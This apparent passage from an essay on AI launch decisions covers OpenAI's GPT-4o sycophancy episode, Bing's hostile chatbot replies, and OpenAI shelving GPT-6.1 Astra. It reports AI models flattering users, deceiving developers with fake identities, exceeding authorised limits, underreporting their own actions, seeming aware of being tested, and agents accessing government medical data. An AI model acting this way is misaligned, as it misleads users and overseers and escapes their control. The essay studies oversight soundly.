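OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The fuller account of 2 May added promises about how the company would decide on launches, and the evidence that it has kept them is uneven.

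| Promise | Evidence since |
|---|---|
| Treat behaviour such as deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 over deception and overstepping; this says little about personality |
| Add sycophancy tests to the launch process | GPT-5 was less flattering in outside comparisons, which fits the promise but doesn't show what OpenAI tested |
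| Give more weight to hands-on testing | Outsiders can't see how much weight testers' views get in a launch meeting |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase for volunteers | OpenAI promised this only "in some cases", so skipping it for a given launch wouldn't break the promise |
| Offer a choice of default personalities | Users could choose from several, including "candid" and "quirky", by late 2025 |

Outsiders can most easily check the promise to offer a choice of personalities, because that is a product feature. The other promises concern meetings that the public can't observe.

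The commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, according to four employees. He said the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A team with that goal has a reason to favour a version that brings people back, even if it also wants to avoid another HH.

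### Earlier warnings about Bing

OpenAI and Microsoft had already been through a bad launch despite early signs of trouble. In February 2023, Microsoft released a preview of a Bing chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he was not happily married.

People in India had seen similar behaviour months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, using earlier models. On 23 November 2022, a user wrote on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed", Fortune (2023) reported. According to The Star (2023), when another user asked how to give feedback, the chatbot replied that it didn't learn from feedback and was "perfect and superior".

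The forum posts were worth investigating even though there were only a few. The users had quoted the replies, so testers could have tried to reproduce them, and the behaviour was far outside what anyone would want from a search engine. Still, a few posts are weak evidence of how often a chatbot turns hostile, and companies receive many odd complaints.

The average feedback from the public preview was reassuring. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, reported that 71% of feedback on the AI answers was a thumbs-up. If one rated answer in a thousand had been a threat, removing all the threats would have raised that figure by at most about 0.1 percentage points. The worst replies also came in long conversations, while many people used Bing for ordinary searches.

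According to Microsoft, it and OpenAI set up their joint Deployment Safety Board's processes in 2021 to review powerful models before first release or wider deployment, and used them for GPT-4. According to a summary by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board of directors, learned of the test informally after a directors' meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

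Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had after the New Yorker's article appeared. That confirmation doesn't establish whether Microsoft bypassed the board, a claim that rests on the magazine's reporting. The Star describes the chatbot in the forum complaints as an older model, so those complaints may be unrelated to the GPT-4 test. The Wall Street Journal separately reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

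If the New Yorker's account is right, better tests could not have prevented the board's failure, because reviewers can't block a trial that nobody sends them. A rule about releases therefore has to define "release", and the definition should include trials with members of the public who don't know which model they are using.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorised limits and one of reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive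 Than Predecessor'*).

These two faults are worse together than apart. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to free space on a shared drive, and it deletes a colleague's archive. If the agent reports the deletion, the colleague can restore the archive before its backup expires. If it reports only that the drive has more space, nobody will know that the archive needs restoring.

Cancelling the launch had drawbacks for OpenAI. The company announced the decision a day before DevDay, its developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) considers whether OpenAI was seeking publicity, but notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

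The decision is good evidence that alignment failures can now stop a launch at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that the company would decide the GPT-4o case differently today, because the warnings about GPT-6.1 came from evaluations. In 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. The GPT-6.1 decision shows that it will act on measurements. To show that it will also act on testers' impressions, OpenAI would have to hold back a model because a few experienced testers disliked how it behaved, even though it did well on every test.

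Comparison with the previous model also sets a moving standard, so a new model could do better than its predecessor and still be unsafe. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the already released GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive developers. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes its behaviour there harder to interpret.

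Outsiders can't tell how close the decision was. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford points out that OpenAI has not publicly defined the two behaviours. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supports the decision but says the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

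OpenAI said it would build future versions of GPT-6 from the same base model while working on the faults, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Barez warns that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the cause in place. Over-optimising a reward model raises the same difficulty. A developer that trains against a failed test needs a different test to find out whether the fault has gone.

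### How much should a few warnings count?

Letting five testers outweigh thousands of users can be reasonable because the testers and the A/B test provided evidence about different things. The A/B test measured whether users liked the update, and they would probably have liked it whether it was better or merely more flattering.

Suppose one update in ten has a serious sycophancy problem. Updates without the problem do well in A/B tests 80% of the time, and sycophantic ones do well 90% of the time because people enjoy flattery. A good result raises the chance of a problem from 10% to about 11%. With a million more users, the test would measure approval more precisely but would be no better at separating the two kinds of update.

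Suppose the hands-on testers object to an update. They object to 60% of sycophantic updates, but how strongly their objection suggests sycophancy also depends on how often they object to sound updates.

| Sound updates that testers object to | Chance of a problem after an objection | Hold the launch if a bad launch costs at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 1.3 times as much as a needless delay |
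| 30% | 20% | 4 times as much |
| 60% | 11% | 8 times as much |

The last column comes from comparing the two possible mistakes, and it assumes that the extra time would reveal any problem. Holding the launch is worthwhile if

chance of a problem × cost of a bad launch > chance of no problem × cost of a needless delay

In the first row, the risk of even a fairly minor mistake justifies waiting. In the last row, the testers object to sound and flawed updates equally often, so their warning doesn't help tell whether an update is flawed.

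A developer that can restore the old model within days, as OpenAI did, can reasonably argue that a bad launch will do little harm if people notice the fault at once and it does its damage slowly. The argument is weak when someone acts on bad advice the same evening, or when the fault is as pleasant as flattery and most users don't complain.

False alarms are common enough to take seriously. Lambert says that odd models often appear during development and that testers can convince themselves that a model is good or bad. Testers who spent months shaping the old model's personality may also dislike a new one just because it is different, as some users who protested against GPT-5 may have done.

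A specific warning such as "it praises bad business plans" is easier to check than a vague one such as "it feels off." A team can turn the specific warning into a test in an afternoon. The team collects weak plans, gets an answer to each from both the current model and the candidate, and has people count the undeserved praise without knowing which model wrote which answer. If the current model praises 12% of the plans and the candidate 24%, the team needs about 160 plans per model to detect the difference reliably, according to the sample-size formula used earlier. Detecting a rise in rare complaints can take millions of answers, so a good hunch from a tester is a very efficient way to find out where to look.

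A warning that conflicts with the A/B test therefore only has to justify a few days' delay and a targeted test. OpenAI framed its 2025 choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", which leaves out the option of taking a week to check whether the testers were right.

### Rules written before the results

People find it easier to agree on a limit before they know which model will fail it. Once a launch date is set, a borderline result tends to start arguments about whether the test was fair. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, some of its safety staff felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol to meet a date chosen by the company's leaders, according to three people cited in a report carried by the Sun Journal. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a party celebrating the model.

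A rule set in advance might block a candidate model from launching if it endorses users' false beliefs more often than the current model does on a fixed set of prompts. Product managers can then plan for a possible delay, and a safety researcher doesn't have to persuade colleagues who are expecting a launch.

Such rules can also block good models by chance. Suppose a developer has 20 independent blocking tests, and a sound model fails each one 5% of the time. The chance that it fails at least one is

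1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

A team that sees most of its sound candidates blocked will soon start looking for reasons to make exceptions. One solution is to repeat any failed test on fresh prompts and block the launch only if the model fails again. The chance of wrongly blocking a sound model then falls to about 5%. But if each test catches a real fault 80% of the time, requiring two failures catches it only 64% of the time. For the most dangerous faults, it may be better to accept more false alarms and block on the first failure.

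Rules can't cover a fault that nobody has thought of. In April 2025, no rule would have caught HH, because OpenAI had not yet built a test for its fault. A developer could let a few named testers pause a launch for a fixed time, perhaps five working days, without having to prove anything. Leaders could end the pause early only by writing down the objection and their reasons for overruling it.

That record would also help with later decisions. The table above depends on how often testers object to sound updates, and a developer can't know this unless it records every warning, including those that came to nothing, which people tend to forget. If OpenAI had kept such a record for its earlier GPT-4o updates, its leaders would have had some basis for deciding how seriously to take the testers' doubts about HH.

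### Should the developer decide alone?

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 but that no private company should make such decisions. Having the best model on the market is worth a lot of money, and a company that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI's caution also doesn't restrain Google, Meta or SpaceX. Jackson adds that OpenAI has repeatedly failed to contain its models, and criticises it for apparently taking weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

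The experts quoted by Science Media Centre largely agree. Barez welcomed the decision but called for independent oversight of how companies make such decisions, and Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wants enforceable, government-led rules.

Outside control is difficult in practice because the developer has most of the information. An outsider with ten days' access can't repeat months of testing, and a government office that reviewed every personality update would be overwhelmed. It would also be odd for officials to decide how warm a chatbot should sound. The argument for outside control is much stronger for models that might attack computer systems than for models that sound too enthusiastic, although HH shows that the boundary isn't always clear. Barez also worries that companies could capture the regulation and the evaluators for their own benefit.

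For now, the public depends largely on the developer's own controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes controls for each stage of a model's life: sandboxing during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use the model, and protections against misuse and misalignment after public release. A company's description of its own controls is weak evidence that they work, but the cancelled October launch suggests that OpenAI's alignment tests can affect its release decisions.

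An outside auditor could provide the kind of independent oversight Barez wants without repeating all the developer's tests. The auditor could find out whether the company ran the tests it had promised and whether anyone overrode a failed one, neither of which the public can see. In a case like HH, where every formal test looked good, the auditor would also need to read the testers' notes and talk to the people who wrote them.
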